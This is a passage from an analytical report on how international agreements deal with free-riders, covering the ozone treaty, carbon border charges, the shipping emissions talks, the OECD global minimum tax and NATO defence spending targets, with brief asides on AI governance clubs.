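The trade ban's effect is hard to measure because, as Barrett notes, members never had to impose it. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the treaty's amendments. Trade may have given countries a reason to join, but governments that open their markets may also be keener on treaties in general.

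The timing of China's and India's entry suggests that the fund mattered too. The trade ban was in the 1987 text, but China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay.

The low cost of substitutes and the large benefits to rich countries probably explain most of the early cuts. Countries with much less to gain probably joined because of the threat of losing trade and the offer of money. Without these incentives, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

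### How scientists discovered illegal CFC-11

Members report their own production and consumption, so a government could miss illegal production or conceal it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, had been falling more slowly than expected since about 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, even though countries were reporting almost no production.

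In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions, and weather models showed where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they were using CFC-11.

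China inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, and by 2019 CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their previous level. The treaty's members did not need to use trade penalties against China. But it took about six years to discover the violation, even though CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and has no natural source. Scientists could not locate the source of the rest of the increase because much of the world had no suitable monitoring stations.

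### Would a climate club work?

Fossil fuels are much harder to target than CFCs, because almost everything that countries trade takes energy to make. The lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected to Sunstein's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties partly because a far broader range of activities causes climate change. A ban on trading a narrow group of products is easier to design, which is one reason some proposals for AI clubs focus on advanced chips.

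The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way around this problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would each keep a carbon price at or above an agreed level and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. This would avoid having to calculate the emissions from making each product, which can differ even between identical goods from the same country.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club was stable. With a carbon price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. But with a price of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest he tried, could not sustain high participation. The club thus works best at carbon prices below those the EU has usually charged its own industry since 2021.

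In Nordhaus's model, members gain from imposing a modest tariff because outsiders bear part of the cost, so the threat of a tariff is credible. However, Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes changing international trade law to forbid retaliation. Governments might reject or ignore such a change.

A dispute over steel shows how effective retaliation can be. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes, ruled against them. The EU prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. Barrett presents this as successful enforcement, but retaliation could put the same pressure on a climate club's members to drop their tariffs.

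Differences between countries may weaken the threat too. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models an embargo in a world with two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and climate damage. The embargo made a global agreement stable in some cases, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

### The EU's carbon border charge

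The EU has gone further than anyone else in charging for carbon at the border. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to start reporting emissions in 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported since January 2026. The importer pays roughly what an EU producer would have paid for the same emissions, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

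The charge is milder than Nordhaus's tariff or the ozone treaty's trade ban. It is meant to stop production moving to countries with weaker climate policies, and a country that exports little steel or cement to Europe can ignore it. But it gives governments one reason to price carbon themselves, because they then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. The global minimum tax uses a similar incentive. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, though it also had other reasons.

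Many governments have responded angrily to the EU's carbon border charge. Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025) says India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed it unilaterally. Developing countries also consider it unfair to impose Europe's carbon price on their industries. Das's *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (2026) reports that small Indian steel exporters face new reporting costs as well as the charge itself. By November 2026, global opposition was growing, according to Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026).

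Russia has challenged the EU's carbon border charge at the WTO. The EU objected to Russia's first request for a panel of judges in July 2026, but EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that a second request succeeded. Ziegler's *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme* (2026) notes that the panel, set up on 25 September, will also examine an alleged export subsidy in the EU's carbon market.

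Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024), in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, warned that unilateral measures like the EU's might only provoke retaliation. They prefer treaties for single industries, such as aluminium. Members would adopt a cleaner production method and buy aluminium only from one another, and richer members would help poorer ones pay. This is much closer to the ozone treaty than the EU's approach is, but governments have not yet tried it for aluminium.

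### The shipping charge

Shipping seemed a promising industry for such a treaty. It produces nearly 3 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, already has an effective penalty. Ports can refuse ships that do not meet its technical standards. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, this penalty matters more to shipowners as more countries join. Barrett and colleagues report that ships meeting MARPOL's specifications now carry over 99 per cent of oil.

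In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft plan for the first global charge on an industry's emissions. As Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the plan, ships would have had to reduce their emissions per unit of energy used, with a looser and a stricter target for each year. Ships that missed the targets would have had to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far they fell short. The money would have gone into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

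The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported a global charge on shipping emissions. In October 2025, after these threats, governments approved a Saudi motion to delay the decision for a year, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

The threats penalised countries for joining, while the ozone treaty penalised them for staying out. In the ten-state example with a trade ban, suppose one hostile outsider reduces every member's payoff by 1. The tipping point rises from five members to seven, so an outsider strictly gains by joining only after eight others have joined.

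IMO members met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not vote on the plan. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States still rejected any global carbon levy and proposed a voluntary reward scheme. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that some delegations also argued that the relevant part of MARPOL does not allow compulsory payments.

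The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules and checks later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, but avoiding a vote gives opponents an influence similar to the veto they have at the climate talks.

Members agreed instead on an outline for a weaker text. It would start with a single target and let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions rather than pay into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that companies could earn a return on these investments, and so profit from missing their targets. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and 2030 would be the first year in which ships had to comply. Talks resume in April 2027, but even the weaker text may not get enough votes.

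## How does the global minimum tax deal with countries that stay out?

If a country taxes a large multinational at less than 15 per cent, the global minimum tax lets participating countries where the group operates collect the difference. A tax haven that stays out therefore loses revenue without becoming more attractive to most companies. Many havens have joined for this reason. The United States instead threatened to retaliate and obtained an exemption for its own companies.

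### Why countries undercut one another's tax rates

Multinationals can move profits more easily than factories. In one common method, a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the group's patents and charges the other subsidiaries for using them. If this moves €100 million of profit from a country with a 25 per cent tax rate to one with a 5 per cent rate, the group saves €20 million in tax, perhaps without moving any employees.

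Small countries have the most to gain from low rates because they have little domestic tax revenue to lose. Suppose the companies in a small country earn €1 billion a year, so a 25 per cent tax raises €250 million. If the country cuts its rate to 5 per cent, it collects €50 million from those companies. But if the low rate attracts €10 billion of foreign profit, the country collects another €500 million and ends up €300 million better off. If that profit came from countries that charge 25 per cent, those countries lose €2.5 billion in tax.

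Larger countries cut their own tax rates to limit their losses to tax havens. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) reports that the average corporate tax rate in the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, fell from more than 47 per cent in the early 1980s to 23.3 per cent in 2021. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026) describes this as a collective-action problem, because governments that would like to tax multinationals more fear losing profits and investment to other countries. The temptation to undercut other countries' tax rates is even stronger than the temptation to free-ride on a climate treaty, because a tax haven also takes revenue directly from countries that keep their rates up.

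The OECD first tried to curb tax competition in 1998, when its report *Harmful Tax Competition* called on governments to abolish special low-tax regimes aimed at foreigners. Luxembourg and Switzerland, both members, abstained. In 2000 the OECD listed 35 tax havens and threatened joint "defensive measures" against any that refused to cooperate. But in 2001 the new Bush administration said it would not help dictate other countries' tax rates, and without American support the threat was empty. The OECD reduced its demands to transparency and the sharing of information about taxpayers.

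### Who collects the missing tax?

The minimum tax that governments agreed in 2021 does not require the consent of tax havens. It covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million and sets a minimum effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit) of 15 per cent, applied separately to each country where a group operates.

Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays €5 million there, which is €10 million less than the minimum. Ignoring exemptions for real business activity, three rules decide who can collect the missing €10 million, in this order:

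1. The haven can collect it with a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the haven does not, the country of the group's parent company can. This is officially the "income inclusion rule", or the parent rule for short.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share the money, in proportion to the employees and physical assets it has in each. This is the "undertaxed profits rule", or the backstop rule.

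| Who applies the rules | Who gets the missing €10 million | Haven's revenue | Group's total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The haven | The haven | €15 million | €15 million |
| The parent's country, but not the haven | The parent's country | €5 million | €15 million |
| Only other countries | Those countries | €5 million | €15 million |
| Nobody | Nobody | €5 million | €5 million |

As long as some other country applies the rules, the group pays €15 million whatever the haven does. The haven therefore gains €10 million by introducing a top-up tax, and the group has no tax reason to leave. In the ten-state example, by contrast, staying out always saved a state 2.5.

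This can work without universal membership. Suppose the haven hosts ten such groups, and other countries' rules cover only some of them. If the haven introduces a top-up tax, the covered groups will stay, and we assume that all the others leave. Without the tax, the haven collects €5 million from each of the ten groups, or €50 million. With the tax, it collects €15 million from each covered group, or €45 million if there are three and €60 million if there are four. So the haven gains from joining once other countries cover four of the ten groups. The share would have to be somewhat higher if the haven also valued the jobs and fees that the departing groups bring.

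A similar rule for AI might let member countries regulate foreign developers that do business with them. The tax rule has the advantage that a country can easily collect money from a company with staff and property on its territory.

The minimum tax leaves groups some reason to shift profit. A group that moves €100 million from a country with a 25 per cent rate to a haven now saves €10 million instead of €20 million. The rules also exempt some profit, based on a group's payroll and physical assets in each country. Governments can therefore still use low taxes to attract factories and offices, but they gain less by attracting profits that exist mainly on paper.

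### How many countries have joined?

Far fewer countries and territories have put the plan into law than endorsed it in 2021. Koch and colleagues found information on 218 jurisdictions, and 155 of them had adopted none of the three rules by 2026.

| Jurisdictions applying each rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 |
| Parent rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Backstop rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

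Most of the parent and backstop rules are in European countries, largely because EU law requires member states to adopt them, although it lets those with few multinationals wait. The United States, China and India have adopted none of the three rules.

Tax havens have mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Of the 22 jurisdictions that Koch and colleagues classify as havens, 14 have a domestic top-up tax, which brings them revenue, but only 5 have the backstop rule. Bermuda had no corporate tax but now charges large multinationals 15 per cent, which is in effect a top-up tax. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands have not adopted any of the rules and still charge no corporate tax.

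Some statistical evidence also suggests that countries respond to one another's rules. Koch and colleagues compared the adoption of domestic top-up taxes in 104 countries with the rules in each country's ten largest sources of foreign investment. A country was about 8 percentage points more likely to have a top-up tax if the share of those investor countries with a parent rule was 10 percentage points higher. This is only a correlation, and they found no similar one for the backstop rule.

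Joining has proved profitable for several low-tax countries. Ireland has kept its ordinary 12.5 per cent rate and tops up the tax on large groups to 15 per cent. Its deputy prime minister expects the top-up to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, according to *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026), which uses the tax's official name. Much of the money therefore goes to the places that did most to create the problem, but this revenue is also what persuades them to join.

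### Has it raised revenue and reduced profit shifting?

The tax has raised less than the OECD predicted. The forecasts below come from International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*, the OECD's *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024) and a newer OECD assessment (2026). The first-year estimate comes from Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*.

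| OECD figure | Extra revenue a year | Share of global corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, January 2023 | $220 billion | 9% |
| Forecast, January 2024 | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% |
| Estimate for 2024, the first year | $90–124 billion | 2.4–3.4% |
| Forecast including the US exemption, July 2026 | | 3.2–5.4% |

The first year was not a full test, because no country applied the backstop rule until 2025 and many did not yet have a domestic top-up tax. The first-year figure is an estimate, not a count of money received. In *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, OECD researchers compared multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began. They found that effective tax rates rose among the covered groups, with no significant fall in investment or employment. But groups near the threshold are small for multinationals,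 and the largest ones may respond differently.

In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) argues that the tax was probably unnecessary. He points out that effective rates rose most for companies whose home country had a parent rule, and concludes that governments could have taxed their own multinationals without an international agreement. The United States had done so since 2017. However, a government that does this alone puts its companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, which may explain why few others had set a comparable minimum before 2021. Michel is more convincing when he says it is too early to rule out a fall in investment, since one year is a short time for companies to change their plans.

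Most groups had to file their first returns by the end of June 2026, and early evidence on compliance is patchy. Indonesia's tax authority identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to fall under the rules, but only 25 per cent had complied by October, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026).

Evidence on profit shifting is weaker still. The OECD estimates that the tax will eventually reduce it by 23 to 45 per cent, but this estimate comes from a model rather than observed behaviour. Headline tax rates seem to have stopped falling. Koch and colleagues report that the average rate among OECD members rose from 23.3 per cent in 2021 to 24.2 per cent in 2025, and the average among tax havens from 13.3 to 14.6 per cent. The agreement may have helped, but governments also needed money after the pandemic.

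Some competition has moved from tax rates to subsidies, which the rules treat more generously than tax cuts. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country and pays €15 million in tax. If the country cuts its tax by €5 million, the effective rate falls to 10 per cent and the group owes a €5 million top-up, which cancels the benefit. If the country instead pays the group €5 million as a refundable tax credit, the rules count the payment as income. The effective rate is then 15 divided by 105, or 14.3 per cent, and the top-up is only €0.75 million.

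Singapore, Ireland and Bermuda, among others, have introduced or redesigned credits to take advantage of this. Poorer countries are at a disadvantage. They have often attracted investors with tax holidays, which cost them no cash up front, and many can't afford to pay refundable credits instead.

### How did the United States get an exemption?

The 2017 American minimum tax applied to US groups' foreign profits at roughly 10 per cent. The Biden administration supported the global agreement in 2021, but Congress never adopted its rules. Other countries could therefore expect to apply the backstop rule to American groups, and eventually to their low-taxed profits in the United States.

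President Trump rejected the agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He declared in a memorandum that it had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress adopted it (Federal Register, *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal*, 2025). He also ordered the Treasury to list possible measures against countries whose taxes were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies.

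That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed a retaliatory tax called Section 899. It would have raised US taxes on companies and investors from countries that applied the backstop rule or certain other taxes. In the House of Representatives' version, the rate would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points. Like the later threat over shipping emissions, it would have penalised countries for taking part in an agreement.

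The other members of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, soon conceded. The US Treasury announced a deal on 26 June 2025. Two days later the G7 (2025) published a statement proposing to exempt American groups from the parent and backstop rules. The Senate dropped Section 899 in return, as Mondaq's *G7 and US Treasury announce agreement on Pillar Two and Section 899* explains. The 147 countries and territories in the OECD's tax negotiations accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026 as part of the "side-by-side" package.

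For financial years starting in 2026 or later, a group with its ultimate parent in the United States can opt out of both the parent rule and the backstop rule, for its operations everywhere. It still has to pay:

- ordinary corporate tax wherever it operates
- domestic top-up taxes, which the exemption does not switch off, as Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* notes
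- the American minimum taxes, including the one on foreign profits.

The American tax on foreign profits is less strict than the global one because it is mostly based on a group's average rate across countries. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent, and another €100 million in a country that taxes it at 25 per cent. Its average foreign rate is 15 per cent. Since 2026 a rate of about 14 per cent has generally been enough to avoid further US tax, so the group owes none. Under the global rules, it would owe €10 million on its profit in the haven.

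A tax haven that stays out loses revenue to other countries and can do little about it. But the United States could threaten foreign companies that depended on its market. The minimum tax can work without universal membership, but members might not enforce it against a country powerful enough to retaliate.

### Did the package rescue the minimum tax or dilute it?

Supporters of the package argue that it saved the agreement from collapse. The Senate dropped the retaliatory tax, countries kept their laws, and American groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes a trade in which the United States got its exemption and other countries got a renewed commitment that domestic top-up taxes apply first. Sarson, in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption*, also thinks the tax has survived, contrary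 to reports that it had ended.

Clausing disagrees, arguing that the exemption has weakened the agreement and created more room for tax competition and profit shifting. European groups now face stricter rules than their American rivals, so European governments may ask for similar treatment. Only the United States qualified in January 2026, but Koch and colleagues note that other countries could set up parallel systems. Brazil has asked for its own carve-out. Chinese groups remain subject to the foreign rules, though several of the largest expect to pay little. The carmaker BYD set aside about €1.2 million for top-up taxes in 2024, or 0.02 per cent of its profit.

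Michel doubts that the exemption cost much, because American groups already paid the US minimum tax and the global tax had a smaller effect on them in 2024. The OECD's latest revenue forecast is well below its 2024 forecast, but the difference does not measure the cost of the exemption because the latest forecast also uses newer data and a better model.

Zorka Milin, a tax transparency campaigner, told the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. This seems right for now, but the outcome depends on whether havens keep their top-up taxes. In the earlier example, a haven gained from its top-up tax only if other countries' rules covered at least four of its ten groups. If seven of the ten are American, the exemption leaves only three covered, and the haven would do better to abolish its top-up tax. The number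 of jurisdictions with top-up taxes has kept rising so far, although governments probably planned many of these taxes before the exemption.

### Has sharing bank information worked better?

Tax authorities have had more success against individuals who hide money in foreign bank accounts. Before the 2010s, they usually had to ask another country about a particular person, which didn't help if they didn't know whom to suspect. Under automatic exchange, banks identify their foreign customers and report their accounts every year, and governments pass the information to each customer's home country.

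American pressure helped start this system. FATCA, a US law passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to report their American customers or face a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from the United States, which few banks could afford to ignore. The OECD published a similar common standard in 2014. Exchanges under it began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

Economists can measure the effect of the Common Reporting Standard because countries started applying it at different times. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in 2020 that it had reduced foreigners' bank deposits in tax havens by 11.5 per cent. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* found that households still held financial wealth equal to about 10 per cent of world GDP in havens, but that only about a quarter of it escaped tax. The report estimated that this form of evasion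 had fallen by a factor of about three in less than ten years. That estimate depends on assumptions about how much people hid before, but even a much smaller fall would be a considerable success.

RegFollower, citing OECD figures, reports that governments have identified €135 billion in additional revenue since 2009 through tax transparency. That total includes revenue from voluntary disclosures and older forms of information exchange.

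The United States never joined the common standard, and it gives other countries less information than it demands from them. Casi and her colleagues found signs that some deposits had moved from other havens to the United States. As with the minimum tax, smaller financial centres had to change their rules while the United States kept its own.

### Why did the plan to tax digital companies stall?

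Governments negotiated the minimum tax together with a plan to divide up the right to tax the largest multinationals. Under traditional rules, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. A search engine or social network can earn a lot from users in a country where it has no physical presence.

The plan would have applied to groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 per cent. Countries where a group's customers live would have shared the right to tax a quarter of its profit above that margin. A group with revenue of €100 billion and profit of €30 billion, for example, would have had €20 billion of profit above the margin, and those countries could have taxed €5 billion of it.

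The plan required a new treaty because it conflicted with existing tax treaties. The 2023 draft could take effect only if at least 30 countries ratified it and those countries were home to at least 60 per cent of the groups concerned. This gave the United States an effective veto, since so many of the groups are American. US ratification would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, and the treaty never opened for signature. The minimum tax avoided this obstacle because each country could adopt it through its own law.

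Several governments had already introduced digital services taxes, usually a few per cent of revenue from online advertising, marketplaces or similar services. France did so in 2019 and the UK in 2020, and the treaty would have required both to abolish them. The OECD warned in 2023 that if the reform failed, more such taxes and the resulting trade disputes could reduce global output by up to 1 per cent, as Business Standard reported. Canada rescinded its own digital tax in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that governments have asked the OECD for a plan to continue its work on the subject.

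### The UN tax convention talks

Many developing countries think the OECD's rules favour its rich members and want the United Nations to take over. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly approved the outline of a framework convention on international tax by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The United States and the UK voted against it. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the remaining negotiators aim to finish a text in 2027.

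European governments have stayed in the talks but resist some of the main proposals. In November 2026 the Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* criticised the EU and the UK for opposing a change that it thinks could bring governments $394 billion in total. The Tax Justice Network campaigns for the convention, so its estimate may be optimistic. Developing countries have enough votes to adopt a text without Europe or the United States, but most large multinationals have their headquarters there or in other countries that did not vote for the talks. A convention without those countries would have to rely on taxes that its members can collect from foreign companies themselves, and the United States might retaliate against those taxes too.

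## Why did NATO members miss their spending target for years and then meet it?

NATO members pledged in 2014 to move towards the alliance's target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, but most reached it only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Fear of Russia probably explains most of the increase. Allies bordering Russia or Ukraine raised their spending early, while others that had made the same pledge did much less. The pledge seems to have helped a little, and doubts about whether the United States would still defend Europe may have as well.

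### Why would large allies pay more than their share?

In the 1960s the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its European allies did, even though they were closer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explained this by treating an alliance's defence as a public good. Forces that deter an attack on one ally also help deter attacks on the others. But each ally considers only its own benefit when deciding how much to spend, and it spends less when its allies spend more.

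The two economists imagined an alliance between the countries of Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. To put numbers on their example, suppose a brigade costs 7.5 whichever country pays for it. Big Atlantis has twice as many people to protect, so each brigade is worth twice as much to it as to Little Atlantis. For both countries, each extra brigade is worth less than the one before.

| Brigade | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both together |
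|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3rd | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 4th | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| 7th | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 8th | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 9th | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy seven brigades and Little Atlantis three. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's seven brigades also protect Little Atlantis. An eighth is worth only 3 to Little Atlantis, so it buys none and gets a third of the total benefit without paying. The alliance also ends up with too few brigades. An eighth would be worth 9 to the two countries together, but only 6 to Big Atlantis, so neither buys it.

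Real alliances are less lopsided. A country that saves money because its allies help defend it can afford more of everything, including defence, so it does not usually cut its own forces to zero. In an all-out war it may not cut them at all. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilised.

A large ally can't easily bargain for a fairer division, though. If it abandoned a small ally and the enemy took that country, the enemy would grow stronger and the large ally would suffer too. The small ally therefore has good reason to doubt a threat to abandon it.

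Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory with 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by the size of their economies and by the share of their economies they spent on defence. The two rankings had a statistically significant correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The United States came first in both, spending 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7 per cent.

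Portugal fits the theory badly. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7 per cent of it on defence, a larger share than any other member except the United States. Without Portugal, the correlation would have been 0.73. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so it had reasons unrelated to NATO to maintain its forces.

When armed forces bring a country private benefits like this, it has less reason to leave the spending to its allies. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that an alliance whose members distrust one another might have larger forces. Greece, which has long-running disputes with its fellow member Turkey, is still one of NATO's highest spenders relative to the size of its economy.

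### Do small allies free-ride more?

Later economists, led by Todd Sandler, built these private benefits into the theory. In their version, weapons differ in how much they help other allies (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015, *Free-riding in alliances*). Nuclear missiles that deter an attack protect the whole alliance, while air defences around one country's cities mostly protect that country. The more an alliance relies on weapons that mostly protect their owner, the less its small members can free-ride. Plümper and Neumayer doubt that the distinction is so clear, because a superpower with good defences may be more willing to risk a war for its allies.

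They also noticed a weakness in the 1964 comparison. The United States had interests and troops worldwide, so it might have spent a larger share than Denmark even if Denmark had not been free-riding. They therefore studied changes in spending between 1956 and 1988. For each smaller ally, they estimated how strongly its spending growth responded to American growth, and to Soviet growth where that was faster. If the two responses totalled less than one, they counted the ally as a free-rider.

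By this measure, most of the smaller allies did free-ride, but the smallest did so no more than the others. Geography mattered more than size. Excluding Portugal, allies free-rode less if they bordered a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact or were a short distance from one by sea, and more if their capital was far from Moscow. However, the measure is rather strict, because some of the growth in American military spending in the 1960s paid for the war in Vietnam, and a European government that did not match it was not necessarily neglecting Europe's defence.

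Josh Alley found little sign of the size effect in other alliances either. According to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, he examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. Statecraft Lab (2021) suggests that members may bargain over contributions, or that an alliance's security is not entirely a public good.

Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, objects to the idea of free-riding itself. He argues that European allies gave up the option of nuclear weapons during the Cold War as part of a bargain with the United States, and that their low spending today reflects that bargain. His argument is more plausible for Germany than for Britain or France, which built nuclear weapons.

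The evidence thus supports only half of the 1966 theory. Many allies have probably relied on American spending, but a country's size is a poor predictor of how much it has done so, and its distance from the threat seems to be a better one.

### What did members promise?

NATO defence ministers first agreed on the 2 per cent guideline in 2006. Friends of Europe's *Why NATO's defence pledge matters* says the guideline was meant to be easy to reach, but defence budgets then fell. Heads of government adopted the target at a summit in Wales in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea.

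NATO members worded the target cautiously. Sceptical Scot's *NATO's 2% target out of reach* (2015) reports that countries below 2 per cent promised to stop cutting the cash they spent, to aim to increase spending in real terms as their economies grew, and to "aim to move towards" 2 per cent within a decade. A country could keep all three promises and still be well short of 2 per cent in 2024. Even countries already at the target promised only to "aim to continue to do so", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2015).

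At The Hague in June 2025, under pressure from President Trump, the allies agreed on a much higher target.

| | Wales, 2014 | The Hague, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target, as a share of GDP | 2% | 3.5% for core defence, such as troops and weapons, plus up to 1.5% for related investment |
| Deadline | 2024 | 2035 |
| Equipment | 20% of the defence budget | No new target |
| National plans | Not required | Each year, showing a "credible, incremental path" |
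| Penalty for missing the target | None | None |

The allies will also review the new target in 2029. Both non-binding pledges resemble the Paris Agreement's system of pledge and review, except that all NATO members have the same target, which makes it easy to see who is behind.

Spain refused to accept the new target. It reached an agreement with NATO that exempts it, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). The Spanish government said it could provide the forces NATO had asked for by spending about 2.1 per cent of GDP, but NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, replied that this would take 3.5 per cent. No other ally opted out, Fox Business' *How much are NATO member countries spending on defense?* reports, and Spain repeated its objection in 2026.

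### How much has spending risen?

The figures below for 2025 and 2026 are NATO's from July 2026, as reported in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), except the 2025 average, which comes from NATO (2026). The earlier averages come from Euronews (2025), and the earlier counts come from CSIS and the Heritage Foundation's *NATO's Underspending Problem*. The counts leave out Iceland, which has no armed forces.

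| Year | Members spending at least 2% of GDP | Average for Europe and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 27 | 1.40% |
| 2024 | 23 of 31 | 1.99% |
| 2025 | 28 of 31 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 30 of 31 | 2.53% |

Five members expect to exceed the new 3.5 per cent target for core defence in 2026, nine years early. They are Lithuania (5.33 per cent), Estonia (5.11), Latvia (4.92), Poland (4.68) and Greece (3.65). Many others are still close to the old target. Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) puts Belgium at 2 per cent and Portugal and Italy at 2.1. Among the larger economies, France is at 2.22 per cent, the UK at 2.56 and Germany at 2.69.

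By contrast, American defence spending is now about 3.2 per cent of GDP, down from 3.71 per cent in 2014, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026). The United States still spends more than all the other allies combined, at $850 billion compared with $634 billion. But the Baltic states, three of the alliance's smallest economies, now devote a much larger share of their income to defence than the United States does, the reverse of the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser found in 1964. Their theory allows for this if the Baltic states value defence far more because they border Russia, but it then makes no firm prediction about how the size of a country's economy affects the share it spends.

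Spending by Europe and Canada grew by 19 per cent in real terms in 2025 and should grow by another 11 per cent in 2026, NTB's *Rapport* (2026) reports. To reach 3.5 per cent by 2035, their average would have to rise by about 0.11 percentage points a year, less than half the recent pace. But France, Italy and the UK all have trouble finding the money, although the UK has now committed to 3 per cent by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *Rutte calls for stronger Atlantic Alliance amid UK’s defence spending pledge* (2026).

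### Why did three countries drop below 2 per cent again?

NATO announced in its March 2026 annual report that every ally with armed forces had met the 2 per cent target in 2025, though it marked all its figures for that year as estimates. Rutte said that all allies had "reported" spending at or above the target, according to Middle East Online's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada’s defence spending*.

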